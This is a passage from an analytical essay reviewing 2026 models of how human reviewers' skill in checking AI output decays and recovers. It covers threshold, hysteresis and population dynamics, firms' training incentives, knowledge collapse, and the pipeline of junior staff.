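| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods into the breakdown | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed over a long history | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Errors missed during breakdowns | 23.0% | 41.3% |

With the stronger checker, the organization lets practice go because skilled staff add little while the checker works. Staff with a capability of 5.12 raise detection from 47% to 87% next to the weaker checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.9% next to the stronger one, and their practice costs the same in both cases. They would still be valuable in a breakdown, but each working period has only a 3% chance of being followed by one. The organization keeps a little training because the first units of training cost less than practice.

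By its own standard it has chosen well, because it misses fewer errors overall and its costs per period, including the harm from missed errors, are less than half what they are with the weaker checker. A rule requiring it to be able to detect at least half of all errors during any breakdown would raise its costs by about 15%.

Unlike Ines when she considers only the current case, this organization starts to rebuild skill as soon as the checker fails. Detection reaches 36.2% after one period and 62.6% after five. The loss is large, but it isn't hysteresis, because recovering the skill doesn't depend on already having it.

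Staff can start rebuilding their skill at once only because everyone knows that the checker has failed. If it failed silently, they would go on relying on it. The model also assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. But an attacker who could time the errors would introduce them at the start of a breakdown, when staff miss 78.5% of errors.

The parameters are illustrative, and better tools don't always make skill less valuable. Some make an expert's interpretation more useful, which gives the organization reason to keep more skill. The same can happen when false alarms have to stay below about 2.3% and detection is poor, because each addition of information, of any kind, then helps more than the last. Gan and Gan show that even under a strict limit on false alarms, improving the checker still weakens the reserve if the checker and untrained people together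 already detect at least half of the errors. A very accurate checker would meet that condition.

### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

The minimum engagement share described earlier is the amount of involvement that keeps a worker's skill steady. Singh and colleagues also ask whether a firm would choose to involve workers that much. In their model, workers are less capable than the AI, so involving them lowers output today but gives the firm more skilled workers to fall back on if the AI fails in the next period.

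A firm whose workers can't leave aims for a particular skill level. In one of the paper's examples, the AI completes half of all tasks correctly when it works and will fail 35% of the time in the next period. The paper's formula puts the target at about 0.25, half the AI's level. The firm fully involves workers whose skill is below 0.22, partly involves those up to 0.29, and lets everyone above that lose skill. It spends most on the weakest workers because they have the most to learn from the AI and because wages rise faster at higher skill levels. The firm wants only an adequate substitute for the AI, because a better one would cost more than it brings in.

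If the AI failed 25% of the time instead of 35%, the firm would keep nobody in practice, at least within the range of skills the model covers. With the other numbers unchanged, it would pay for no practice at any failure rate below about 10%, however valuable the tasks are. A more valuable task raises the benefit of a good substitute and the cost of involving a worker today in the same proportion, so the task's value doesn't affect the firm's decision. This result assumes that a failure costs the firm only the unfinished task, but a reviewer may be there to prevent an accident that would cost a thousand times as much.

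In the single-firm version of Singh and colleagues' model, skill is useful in the second period only if the AI fails, so making the AI more capable when it works doesn't change how much practice the firm pays for. In Gan and Gan's model, a stronger checker does change the amount of practice, because staff add information even when the checker works.

When workers can change employers, the firm may instead keep its best workers in practice and neglect the weakest. If market wages are the same everywhere, a job that builds skill attracts people, and those just below the AI's level gain the most in future wages and cost the least to involve.

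Because workers can change jobs, a rival can also end up with the skill a firm has paid for. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest no more in skill than they would if workers could not leave, and usually less. In one example, two identical firms both understand exactly how skill is lost, yet one keeps its workers fully involved and the other not at all. The firm that invests nothing earns more per worker, 7.73 compared with 7.47, because it later employs some of the people the other has trained.

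### Paying for checks when skill can fade

*Use It or Slowly Lose It*, a 2026 working paper by James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor, combines the problem of paying for attention with the loss of skill. Verifying an imperfect AI's output takes workers effort, and the firm chooses their pay. According to Singh and colleagues, the most profitable level of pay doesn't move in only one direction as the AI improves.

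In the Tuck School of Business podcast episode *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Shumsky and Taylor explain that workers stay alert when an AI is plainly bad and don't need to check a perfect one. In between, they are tempted to pass its output along without checking it, since they don't bear the full consequences of an error. As in Bastani and Cachon's paradox, a better AI then makes it more expensive for the firm to keep workers attentive, and its profit can fall.

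In their model, skill fades faster on complex tasks than on simple ones. For complex tasks, the result is often either a workforce of mostly non-experts who rely on the AI, or experts who stay fully engaged. This could mean that history determines which of two stable outcomes occurs, or only that firms switch sharply from one policy to the other as a task becomes more valuable.

They also find that making skill easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people expect to be able to catch up later. Foresight causes this drop, since someone who never thought about the future wouldn't relax for this reason. In Caosun and Aral's model, by contrast, faster learning leads to less use of AI. But that model uses a single rate for both learning and forgetting, so people who relearn quickly also forget quickly and lose more by not practicing. An employer who offers refresher courses speeds up only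 the relearning, which is closer to what Shumsky describes.

### Choice, mistake or harm to others

A department's staff may lose the ability to catch errors for different reasons. We can distinguish these by asking whether the person in charge would have acted differently if he had known how skill fades, and whether he would have done so if he had borne all the losses himself.

The loss was a *mistake* if the employer would have decided differently had he known more. Suppose he lets Ines's stake fall to 40 for two years, expecting that raising it to 100 will bring her back. If Ines looks only at the current case, he has made a mistake.

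A loss is a *harm to others* if the person who decided would have chosen differently had he borne all the losses. The two-year manager harms the worker in this way. Gan and Gan also consider an organization that has a checker of intermediate strength and bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors. It keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and, when the checker first fails, detects 23% of errors instead of 50%. The harm can also reach people outside the organization. *The AI Skill Trap* argues that workers who use AI gradually lower the quality of data for everyone, and that they use too much of it because none of them bears this harm.

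If neither would have made a difference, the loss was *chosen*. Two examples are the organization in Gan and Gan that bears all the harm, and the worker in Caosun and Aral who sets her own AI use and later produces less.

Warnings and training about skill loss can help only when decision-makers have failed to foresee it. Making a firm liable for missed errors can reduce the harm to its customers, but it wouldn't protect a worker's career. Neither approach would prevent a loss that the decision-maker has already fully considered and accepted, so anyone who wants the skill to survive would have to require or fund its upkeep.

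Some evidence suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of the loss. Singh and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw skills declining, and more than 60% expected a real threat within three to five years. They also cite a study by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked AI for too much help even though they understood the long-term harm. Those learners' loss was closer to a mistake than a choice, because they weren't following a plan they would endorse.

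A loss of skill can also look like a deliberate choice when it results from a bad estimate. The organization in Gan and Gan's model knows how often its checker fails and for how long. A real organization whose checker has worked for five years has almost no data on either. If it assumes breakdowns are rarer than they are, it will keep too little skill, even if it bears all the harm and understands perfectly how skill fades.

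## What kind of threshold each published model contains

Three models from 2026, by Huang and Vishnoi, Krakauer, and Park and colleagues, track how a person's skill and reliance on AI change together. We described their laws of learning earlier. Adding the person's choice of how much to rely on AI produces a point of no return in all three models, but it means something different in each.

The all-or-nothing model of Ines contains two kinds of threshold. At a stake of 100, a skill of 0.5 is the basin boundary between the skilled and dependent outcomes. The stakes of 50 and 250 are *folds*: the skilled outcome disappears below 50, however good she is, and the dependent outcome disappears above 250. An employer has to watch his reviewers' remaining skill near a basin boundary and the stake near a fold, where a small drop in the stake can make even his best reviewer lose her skill.

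A person can also cross a threshold in several ways. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on sudden climate change, distinguishes three that are all relevant here. An outside condition can pass the level at which a stable state disappears, random disturbances can knock a system out of a state that still exists, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up.

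### A boundary that moves as AI improves

Huang and Vishnoi consider a learner who faces many similar tasks and hands a share u of them to AI. Her skill and her delegation change at the rates

change in skill = skill(1 − skill)[(1 − u)(1 − skill) − Δ × u × skill]

change in u = κ × u(1 − u)[(1 − skill)² − (1 − AI skill)²]

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning and κ is how quickly she changes her habits. The squared terms measure how far her work and the AI's work fall short of perfect. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does, and less when it does worse.

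If a rule fixes u, a person's skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. With Δ at 2, someone who must delegate a third of her tasks ends up with half of full skill.

If she chooses u herself, she almost always ends up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and total delegation. When the AI's skill is 0.5 and the other parameters have their default values, the only balance point between these outcomes is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.33. Her work there is exactly as good as the AI's, so she has no reason to change u, and delegating a third of the tasks keeps her skill constant. But this balance is unstable, because if she delegates slightly more, her skill falls below the AI's and she delegates even more. The balance point is a *saddle*, and the basin boundary runs through it.

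The boundary rises with skill, so a more skilled person can delegate more and still recover. A better AI lowers the boundary. The table, calculated from the two equations, shows by how much.

| AI's skill | Saddle | Most that someone with a skill of 0.9 can be delegating and still return to full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Skill 0.5, delegation 33% | 73% |
| 0.8 | Skill 0.8, delegation 11% | 16% |
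| 0.95 | Skill 0.95, delegation 2.6% | 2% |

The skilled corner stays stable as long as the AI is imperfect. A fully skilled person who tries the AI on a few tasks finds that it does slightly worse than she does, and goes back to working alone. The model therefore has path dependence but no fold short of a perfect AI. This stability does little for anyone below full skill, because an AI with a skill of 0.95 leaves them almost no room to experiment with it and still return to working alone.

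How quickly the AI improves also matters. Suppose a trainee has a skill of 0.6 and delegates 20% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. The boundary at her skill is about 43%, so she is on her way to full skill. If the AI's skill jumps to 0.8 that day, the boundary drops to about 5% and she ends up with no skill. If the jump comes after she has reached a skill of 0.75, she will be delegating only about 4%, which is below the new boundary of about 9% at that skill, so she will keep improving.

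This resembles what *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) calls rate-induced tipping, in which a condition changes so fast that a system falls behind its stable state and crosses a boundary. In the usual examples the stable state moves, but here the skilled corner is fixed, so only people who haven't reached it are at risk.

If a learner starts out less skilled than an AI, using it makes her work better at first, but later worse than it would have been without the AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the advantage ends no later than when she would have matched the AI's skill by practicing alone. Starting from a skill of 0.4, she would need about 29 times as long to reach 0.95 as to reach 0.5, so delegating to a better AI can look wise for much longer.

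They prove that the two corners and the boundary follow from the equations. But the equations include the assumption that any lasting difference in quality, however small, eventually pushes delegation all the way to zero or one. In the long run, this is the same all-or-nothing choice that traps Ines, and it flips at the AI's skill level.

Huang and Vishnoi found two outcomes in many variants of the model, including those with noisy comparisons, with several skills, and with an AI whose quality varies from task to task. But in these variants the learner still delegates either every task or none. Even when the AI's quality varies, the learner averages it into one number, whereas a sensible person would delegate only the tasks the AI does well. Someone who always did half of the tasks herself would keep a third of full skill at the default rate of forgetting.

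### A loop between two folds

Krakauer's model has true folds. Its outside condition is the *availability* of a tool, a number a between 0 and 1. With the default values filled in, competence and the share u of the work that a person hands to the tool change at the rates

change in competence = (1 − u)(ceiling − competence) − 1.2 × u × competence

change in u = 3a × temptation × (1 − u) − (1.1 − a) × u

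Temptation is 1/(1 + e^(12(competence − 0.5))), which is close to 1 for a person with little competence and close to 0 for an expert. People rely on the tool more when it is available and they are bad at the task, and they drop it more readily when it is hard to get.

The ceiling is 1 for a fully transparent tool, whose workings a user can reconstruct mentally. The table gives the levels at which competence settles in this case, calculated from the equations.

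| Availability | Trained person who has never lapsed | The same person after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The competent state disappears at an availability of about 0.87. Just below that point, a trained person still has a competence of 0.91 and hands over only 8% of her work, but just above it her competence slides to 0.07 and she hands over 92%. An employer who tracked the level where her competence settles as the tool spread would have little warning of this drop. Cutting availability back to 0.8 or 0.6 then helps her little, because the dependent state persists until availability falls below about 0.38.

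Someone who never learned the task faces the lower threshold from the start. At an availability of 0.6, she stays dependent on a tool that a trained colleague can use without harm. Krakauer concludes that the order of learning matters, and that pupils should learn arithmetic before they get a calculator.

Less transparent tools lower both folds. In the equations, the folds fall to 0.62 and 0.33 when a user can reconstruct 90% of a tool's workings, and to 0.36 and 0.27 when she can reconstruct 80%. Krakauer gives a language model a value of 0.90 when the user verifies its output, before a further deduction for the model's size. At that value, the equations imply that even careful users' skill could collapse once the model is available about two thirds of the time. The 0.90 is a rough estimate and was not measured.

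Below a transparency of about 0.72, the loop disappears and each level of availability leads to only one outcome, usually with low competence. Krakauer describes this as an opaque tool removing the competent state for every user, however skilled. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the tool's ceiling on competence applies to people who learned without it. The simulations also lower a person's starting competence to that ceiling, so an expert navigator who buys a satellite navigation device with a transparency of 0.25 loses three quarters of her knowledge before she uses it.

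The loop also depends on the number 12 in the formula for temptation, which makes temptation fall from 92% of its maximum at a competence of 0.3 to 8% at 0.7. With 6 instead, it would fall from 77% to 23% over the same range, and the equations would have a single outcome at every availability. The studies that Krakauer cites show that people rely on tools more when they are less competent, but they don't settle whether this effect is steep enough to produce a loop. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as indirect.

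A hysteresis loop can also vanish because a skill takes a lot of effort to acquire and maintain. Krakauer adds a term for this effort and finds that as it increases, the two folds move closer together until they meet. Beyond that point, competence falls smoothly as availability rises, but it is low throughout. The absence of hysteresis is a bad sign here because the skilled state no longer exists at any availability.

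Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, also found a fold. They model a person's reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, which affect each other, and let AI alter those effects. When reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable state in which the person keeps both disappears. They call irreversible decline caused by AI a modeling hypothesis that nobody has yet established.

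### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues report that human capability collapses when AI capability, K, passes about 0.85. K is the AI's score on a benchmark divided by a human expert's score, with a maximum of 1. In their law of learning, described earlier, people learn by building on skill they already have. Delegation changes at the rate

change in u = u(1 − u)[γ(K − skill) + δ × average u]

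The γ term is like the comparison in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The δ term represents peer pressure, which makes a person delegate more when others do. The equations therefore work better for a population than for an individual, and Lambiotte classifies the model as a population model.

The equations have two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. The skilled state is stable for any K below 1. At K = 1, the saddle between the two states meets the skilled state, which then loses its stability. So, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the skilled state stays stable as long as the AI is worse than a fully skilled human.

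How did Park and colleagues arrive at 0.85? They simulated 100 people for 200 steps, 50 times at each of 50 values of K. Each person's skill and delegation varied a little at random, and the AI was out of service 5% of the time. Average skill at the end was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. (An average of 0.59 can come from a population in which some people keep nearly all of their skill and others lose it.)

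They attribute the early collapse to random shocks, which push people over the basin boundary while the skilled state still exists. This is plausible in principle, because a higher K brings the saddle closer to the skilled state. The saddle lies at a skill of about 0.78 and a delegation of 0.28 when K is 0.5, at 0.94 and 0.09 when K is 0.85, and at 0.996 and 0.006 when K is 0.99. At a K of 0.99, a very small shock would be enough to push people over the boundary.

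But shocks can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated people didn't start in the skilled state. They started with a skill of about 0.8 and a delegation of about 0.1. At the paper's baseline rates, when everyone is alike, delegation falls only if skill exceeds K + u, which is 0.95 when K is 0.85 and u is 0.1. Someone who delegates a tenth of her work can't get above 0.93. Her delegation therefore grows, which lowers the skill she can sustain, and the population collapses without any random shock.

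From the same start, the equations also lead to collapse at a K of 0.80, but to full skill at 0.70. The simulated collapse comes somewhat later, perhaps because the simulations, unlike the equations, include outages and an AI that can do only 70% of the tasks. When Park and colleagues instead started the equations at a skill of 0.95 and a delegation of 0.02, skill stayed near 1 for values of K up to almost 1.

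The figure of 0.85 therefore seems to be the value at which the basin boundary reaches the chosen starting point, though random shocks make the threshold less sharp. It would be higher for a population that began with more skill or less delegation. It ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 in the paper's sensitivity tests, but those tests varied the model's rates and the scope of the AI while keeping the starting point fixed.

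Park and colleagues give GPT-4, as of March 2023, an average K of 0.86 and conclude that AI had already reached the critical region. But in their equations, 0.86 would have no special significance for a profession whose members start out highly skilled and rarely delegate. A K of 1 would, and GPT-4 already had that score on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. However, matching experts on exam questions is easier than matching them at their jobs, and Park and colleagues treat the benchmark figures as upper bounds.

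They derive the two stable states from three axioms about skill: learning requires existing capability, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. If delegation stays fixed, the resulting law has only one stable level of skill, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. A second stable state appears only if they also assume that people keep delegating more as long as the AI is more capable than they are. They say that current evidence supports the model's rates of decay but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

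### Making the AI worse, or taking it away

Suppose someone has become dependent in each of these models. The table compares what would get her out.

| | Huang and Vishnoi | Krakauer | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside condition | The AI's skill | The tool's availability | The AI's capability compared with an expert's |
| The skilled outcome disappears | Only if the AI is perfect | Above 0.87 | Only if the AI matches a fully skilled human |
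| Lowering the condition frees her | If the AI becomes bad enough | Below 0.38 | Never, once everyone delegates everything |
| Removing the AI restores her skill | Yes, slowly if little is left | Yes, up to the tool's transparency | Yes, slowly if little is left |

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a worse AI raises the basin boundary, and a bad enough AI raises it past any learner who has some skill left and still does some work herself. The longer she has been dependent, the worse the AI has to become for the boundary to pass her. Ines's re-entry threshold rises in a similar way when her skill has no floor.

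The "never" in the table comes from peer pressure, the δ term. When everyone delegates everything, this term is at its maximum and outweighs any shortcoming of the AI, so total dependence is stable even when K is zero. People would keep using a worthless tool because everyone else does. That may be true of some office software, but it seems an odd basis for predicting permanent loss.

Park and colleagues also call total dependence near-absorbing, meaning that a population can leave it only with difficulty. Learning stops when people do none of the work. If someone takes the AI away, learning restarts, but slowly, because there is almost no skill to build on. Their equation gives the recovery time of about 92 units calculated earlier. It doesn't imply their claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

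The three models are more alike in what happens after AI is removed than the papers' wording suggests. In all of them, a person with any skill left improves after working without AI for long enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model and in Park and colleagues' model, recovering to a skill of 0.5 takes about 1.8 times as long from 0.01 as from 0.1. Under Krakauer's linear law, recovery time depends little on how far skill has fallen.

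Whether the recovery lasts depends on what happens when the AI comes back. In Krakauer's model, a person who has fully recovered stays competent at any availability up to 0.87, so a single long break is enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, she also has to limit how much she delegates afterward. With an AI of skill 0.8, a person who goes back to it at a skill of 0.6 relapses if she starts by delegating more than about 5% of her tasks. If she waits until her skill is 0.9, she can start by delegating up to 16% without relapsing.

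### What would a higher stake change?

None of the three models includes pay. They make reliance depend on whether the person or the AI does better work, or on how competent the person is, so we have to work out where a reviewer's stake would enter each model.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, making good work worth more to the learner raises the value of the AI's good work as much as the value of her own. Doubling that reward doubles the difference between the two, which has the same effect as doubling κ. The saddle stays where it is and she reacts faster. A higher reward therefore helps those who are already better than the AI and pushes everyone else toward it. With an AI skill of 0.5, the boundary rises from 43% to about 48% for someone with a skill of 0.6 and falls from 24% to about 19% for someone with a skill of 0.4.

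A reward for working unaided is different because it changes which option is better. Huang and Vishnoi include a penalty for delegating, which has the same effect as lowering the AI's skill. If the AI's skill is 0.95, a penalty of 0.0375 on their scale makes the learner treat it as 0.8. For someone with a skill of 0.9, this moves the boundary from 2% to 16%.

A learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model chooses between her own work and the AI's, whereas a reviewer adds her judgment to the AI's. Suppose Ines would get 95% of changes right if she wrote them herself, and the AI gets 98% right. In the model, she would have reason to delegate more and more. As a reviewer, she can still be very useful, because she needs to spot only some of the AI's 20 errors in 1,000 changes. We therefore shouldn't expect her to give up checking at the point where her skill falls below the AI's.

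Krakauer's model is easier to adapt, because it counts output as a person's own work if she has reconstructed and verified it, so relying on the tool means accepting its output unchecked. Its closest counterpart to a stake is the competence level, 0.5, around which temptation rises steeply. Ines stops checking when her skill falls below 1/(error rate × stake), which is also 0.5 when the AI errs 2% of the time and her stake is 100. A higher stake lowers this threshold, and a more accurate AI raises it.

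At an availability of 0.9, a trained person stays competent if the point is below about 0.49, but once she has become dependent, it has to fall to about 0.1 before she recovers. For an AI that errs 2% of the time, those figures correspond to stakes of about 100 and 500. This model, which has no pay in it, therefore also has separate exit and re-entry thresholds, with a fivefold gap between them. But the thresholds depend on the steepness that Krakauer assumes. If temptation rose half as steeply, a trained person would need a stake of about 460 to stay competent, and a dependent one would need about 25,000 to recover. At a stake of 100, which keeps the point at 0.5, both would end up dependent.

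## Losses that outlast the individual reviewer

Even if Ines never gets her skill back, her employer can replace her with someone who has it, so hysteresis in one person ends when that person leaves. The loss can outlast her only if something else sustains it, such as colleagues who have picked up the same habits, shared knowledge that has gone out of date, or the lack of anyone to train a replacement.

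The published models of groups describe people who produce work, with or without AI. None describes people who check work, so we have to ask in each case what applies to reviewers.

### When people copy what pays

In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, each person works either alone or with AI. Now and then she compares her results with those of someone picked at random, and tends to adopt the other person's way of working if it gives better results. A few people also switch at random, at rate m. Unaided work is worth w × skill. AI-assisted work is worth b − cx, where b is the AI's basic benefit and x is the share of people who use it. The cx is subtracted because AI-assisted outputs resemble one another, so each is worth less when many people produce them. Skill follows the same kind of law as Ines's, with η as its floor.

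Suppose for now that everyone has the average skill. If the whole population takes up AI, the value of unaided work falls by w(1 − η), because people lose skill, and the value of AI-assisted work falls by c, because it has become common. Two stable outcomes exist over some range of b if

w(1 − η) − c > 8m

Lost skill has to reduce the value of unaided work by more than sameness reduces the value of AI-assisted work, and the difference has to be large enough to offset the random switching. For a population, this condition corresponds to the requirement that the two curves cross more than once.

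In their example, w is 1, η is 0, c is 0.25 and m is 0.002, so the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016. As the AI's benefit, b, slowly rises, few people use the AI until b reaches 0.925, and then nearly everyone does. If b falls again, nearly everyone keeps using the AI until b reaches 0.325.

The jump at 0.925 leaves people worse off. According to the equations, the average person's work is worth about 0.95 just before it and 0.68 once everyone has switched. Each person gained by switching when few others had, but together they made AI-assisted work common and lost the skill to do anything else. Just before they give AI up at 0.325, their work is worth less than a tenth of what a fully skilled person could produce alone. (The example is harsh because skill falls all the way to zero.)

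For reviewers, the crowding term mostly disappears, because an approval is worth about the same to Ines however many her colleagues give, whereas a short story is worth less if it resembles a thousand others. With c at zero, the two thresholds are about 0.91 and 0.09, so a department would be about as easy to lose as with crowding, but much harder to win back. Copying may also work differently, because reviewers can see how many changes a colleague gets through more easily than how many errors she catches, so they may copy whoever reads least.

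### Lasting differences between people

People who work alone stay in practice, so they are more skilled than average. The size of this gap depends on ρ, the speed at which skill changes divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. The table uses another of Frigerio and colleagues' examples, in which 40% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6. The second column assumes that half of an unused skill fades in two months.

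| ρ | How long a person's way of working typically lasts | Average skill of those who work alone | Average skill of AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | About 3 days | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | About 4 weeks | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 3 | About 9 months | 0.90 | 0.15 |

These differences weaken the collective lock-in. An AI user who wonders whether to work alone looks at the people who do so now, and they are good at it even if the average person no longer is. The condition for two stable outcomes becomes

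w(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

With the first example's numbers and a ρ of 1, the loop narrows to between 0.79 and 0.96. It vanishes above a ρ of about 2.8, but by that point the workforce has split into experts and people who can do little without AI.

An employer who measured only the average would see 0.6 in every row of the table. If he assigns changes at random and everyone checks them, the three departments also catch the same share of errors. The split department does better if he can send the difficult changes to the experts, though it then depends on fewer people.

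The weaker lock-in depends on an odd copying rule, under which people don't ask whether they could do as well as the person they copy. An AI user with a skill of 0.15 sees a colleague doing well without AI, gives up AI too, and does badly until she has relearned the work. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that copying can hurt the person who does it, and that a different rule might change the results. If the AI user compared her AI-assisted work with what she could produce alone, she would keep using AI, as Ines does. So skilled colleagues help a lapsed reviewer regain her skill only if their example gets her to start working without AI before she benefits from doing so.

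### A tool that needs users

Krakauer also presents a population model as the same instability on a larger scale. Each person either learns a task or relies on a tool that may fail. In the numerical example, learning costs 11.2 in total, relying on a tool that works costs 1.6, and a failure costs 14. The model assumes that a tool with fewer users is less reliable, so the tool never fails if everyone relies on it and fails 60% of the time if nobody does.

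The people in this game give extra weight to bad outcomes. By the paper's formulas, they are indifferent when about 41% of them have learned the task. If more than that have learned it, everyone ends up learning it, and if fewer have, nobody does. (If they simply went by the average cost, relying on the tool would never cost more than about 9, and nobody would learn.)

Krakauer concludes that a society can be trapped in dependence even where broad competence would be better. In this example, though, dependence is better, because each person loses 1.6 when everyone is dependent and 11.2 when everyone is competent. If anything, the trap is the competent outcome. Skill also doesn't fade in the game, so the tool's reliability locks people in, not their lack of practice.

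The assumption about reliability is probably the reverse of what happens in review. When fewer people check an AI's output, its developers hear about fewer errors and so correct fewer. If the AI gets worse as a result, checking becomes more worthwhile, and some reviewers who learn of the decline have reason to start checking again. This feedback pushes toward a stable mix of people who check and people who don't.

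### Knowledge that nobody renews

A reviewer also relies on what other people have found out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. The same effort produces both. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system, and her write-up helps everyone who encounters the bug later. But she investigates to repair her own system, so an AI that tells her how to fix it removes most of her reason to investigate.

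General knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep renewing it by studying their own cases. When general knowledge shrinks, studying one's own case becomes less useful, because people can't interpret what they find. They then make less effort, and general knowledge shrinks further.

Whether this leads to a collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. When the stock of knowledge is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, so half the stock needs a quarter of the effort. If people cut their effort by about 2% when the gain from it falls by 1% (an *elasticity* of 2), halving the stock halves their effort. That is more than enough to maintain the smaller stock, so it recovers. At an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts effort to an eighth, which is too little, and the decline continues. The dividing line is an elasticity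 of 4. Below it, a better AI lowers the stock of knowledge but doesn't create a level from which the stock can't recover.

A community whose stock of knowledge is below a critical level will keep losing knowledge until the stock collapses. A more accurate AI raises that critical level, and past some level of accuracy no stock is large enough. Suppose the critical level is 20 without AI and 50 with it. A community with a stock of 30 will lose its knowledge if it goes on using AI, but would recover under a temporary ban. Acemoglu and colleagues would follow the ban with a permanent limit on the AI's accuracy. A community with a stock of 10 keeps declining even if AI disappears.

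Nobody knows whether the elasticity is anywhere near 4. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that so much depends on an unmeasured quantity, that the proposed remedy is politically infeasible, and that AI may itself produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues examine this last possibility. If AI adds some knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though a more accurate AI still lowers it. They also find that the elasticity has to be higher still if people can study their own cases while adding less to general knowledge.

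The best-known evidence is the decline of the programming forum Stack Overflow. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a paper on how firms produce senior staff, reports that new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models and sped up after their release. The figures show a drop in contributions to one site, but don't measure how much general knowledge programmers have lost or whether they could rebuild it.

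A review department also has a shared stock of knowledge about how the AI tends to fail. Each new version makes different mistakes, so this knowledge quickly goes out of date. If most reviewers stop checking, a colleague who still reads every change no longer hears from them about new kinds of error, and she catches fewer of these errors than before. Her checking skill falls even though she has kept practicing. Acemoglu and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, but the same externality applies, because she gains little from telling the others what she finds.

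### Newcomers with nobody to learn from

Each generation in that model decides once how hard to study and then disappears. In a reply called *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the critic Hollis Robbins objects that the generations never overlap, so the model leaves out the older people who pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability. Older people could keep knowledge going for a while after the young had stopped acquiring it, but in a review department they are also the closest to retirement.

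In the worked model, a reviewer who has stopped checking keeps a skill of 0.2, so a stake of 250 is always enough to make her start again. Someone hired after the department stopped checking has no earlier skill to retain. If she would catch 1 error in 20, she needs a stake of 1,000, and if she would catch none, no stake is high enough. If a tenth of the staff are replaced each year, these newcomers make up half the department within seven years. A bonus large enough to make the old reviewers check again may have no effect on the newcomers.

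Suppose the newcomer reads everything anyway, as Tom does, and recognizes none of the errors. To improve, she has to find out which outputs were wrong. Catrinescu lists three ways a junior can learn this: a senior catches the error, she eventually learns of the consequences, or she does the task without AI and compares. The comparison is of limited use to a beginner, because when her answer differs from that of a very accurate AI, hers is usually wrong. Where a senior signs off on AI agents' work, the senior is held responsible for missed errors, so the junior may never hear of them.

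She also needs to see real faults. If it takes 200 of them to learn what they look like, an AI that errs 2% of the time supplies enough in 10,000 changes, which would take about a year to read full-time at ten minutes each. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would take about twenty years. Collections of past failures can help, and software has many published incident reports. But Catrinescu points out that these cover failures that a company survived and was willing to publish, that no public record exists of one firm's own systems and clients, and that somebody has to teach people how to read the reports.

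Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with juniors and seniors and estimates how long a junior of average skill would have to work without AI to become a senior. Full skill is 1 and a senior needs 0.9. Under the linear law, with a learning rate of 0.2 per year, the answer is

years = 5 × ln[(1 − junior skill)/0.1]

| Year and scenario | Average junior skill | Years to produce one senior |
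|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.73 | 4.9 |
| 2035, baseline | 0.39 | 9.0 |
| 2040, more capable AI | 0.19 | 10.5 |
| 2050, more capable AI that takes over more of the work | 0.07 | 11.2 |

The time nearly doubles by 2035 because juniors hand over more than half of their work and so start with less skill. Over the same period, a team of ten seniors shrinks to 6.8, because the firm lets 1.3 go as surplus and another 1.9 retire without a successor.

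These estimates are for workers in general and rest on assumed values. The learning rate lies between two illustrative figures from Caosun and Aral, and at half that rate the same junior would need twice as long. Under the formula, even a junior with no skill becomes a senior after 11.5 years of practice, so by this measure the loss is always recoverable, if slowly.

That is because the formula includes practice but not teachers. Suppose a department needs eight skilled reviewers and has one left. If each skilled reviewer can train one newcomer every five years and 5% retire each year, their number grows by about 15% a year and reaches eight again after roughly 14 years. If training a newcomer takes ten years, recovery takes more than 40. If no skilled reviewer is left, the number stays at zero, whatever the employer offers, until one arrives from outside.

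A single employer that lacks a senior reviewer can usually hire one from another firm. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary on AI and productivity, warns that this stops working if every firm in an industry cuts junior hiring at once, because nobody will have trained the seniors they all want to hire. It adds that part of a senior's judgment is specific to one firm's clients and history, and an outside hire doesn't bring that part.

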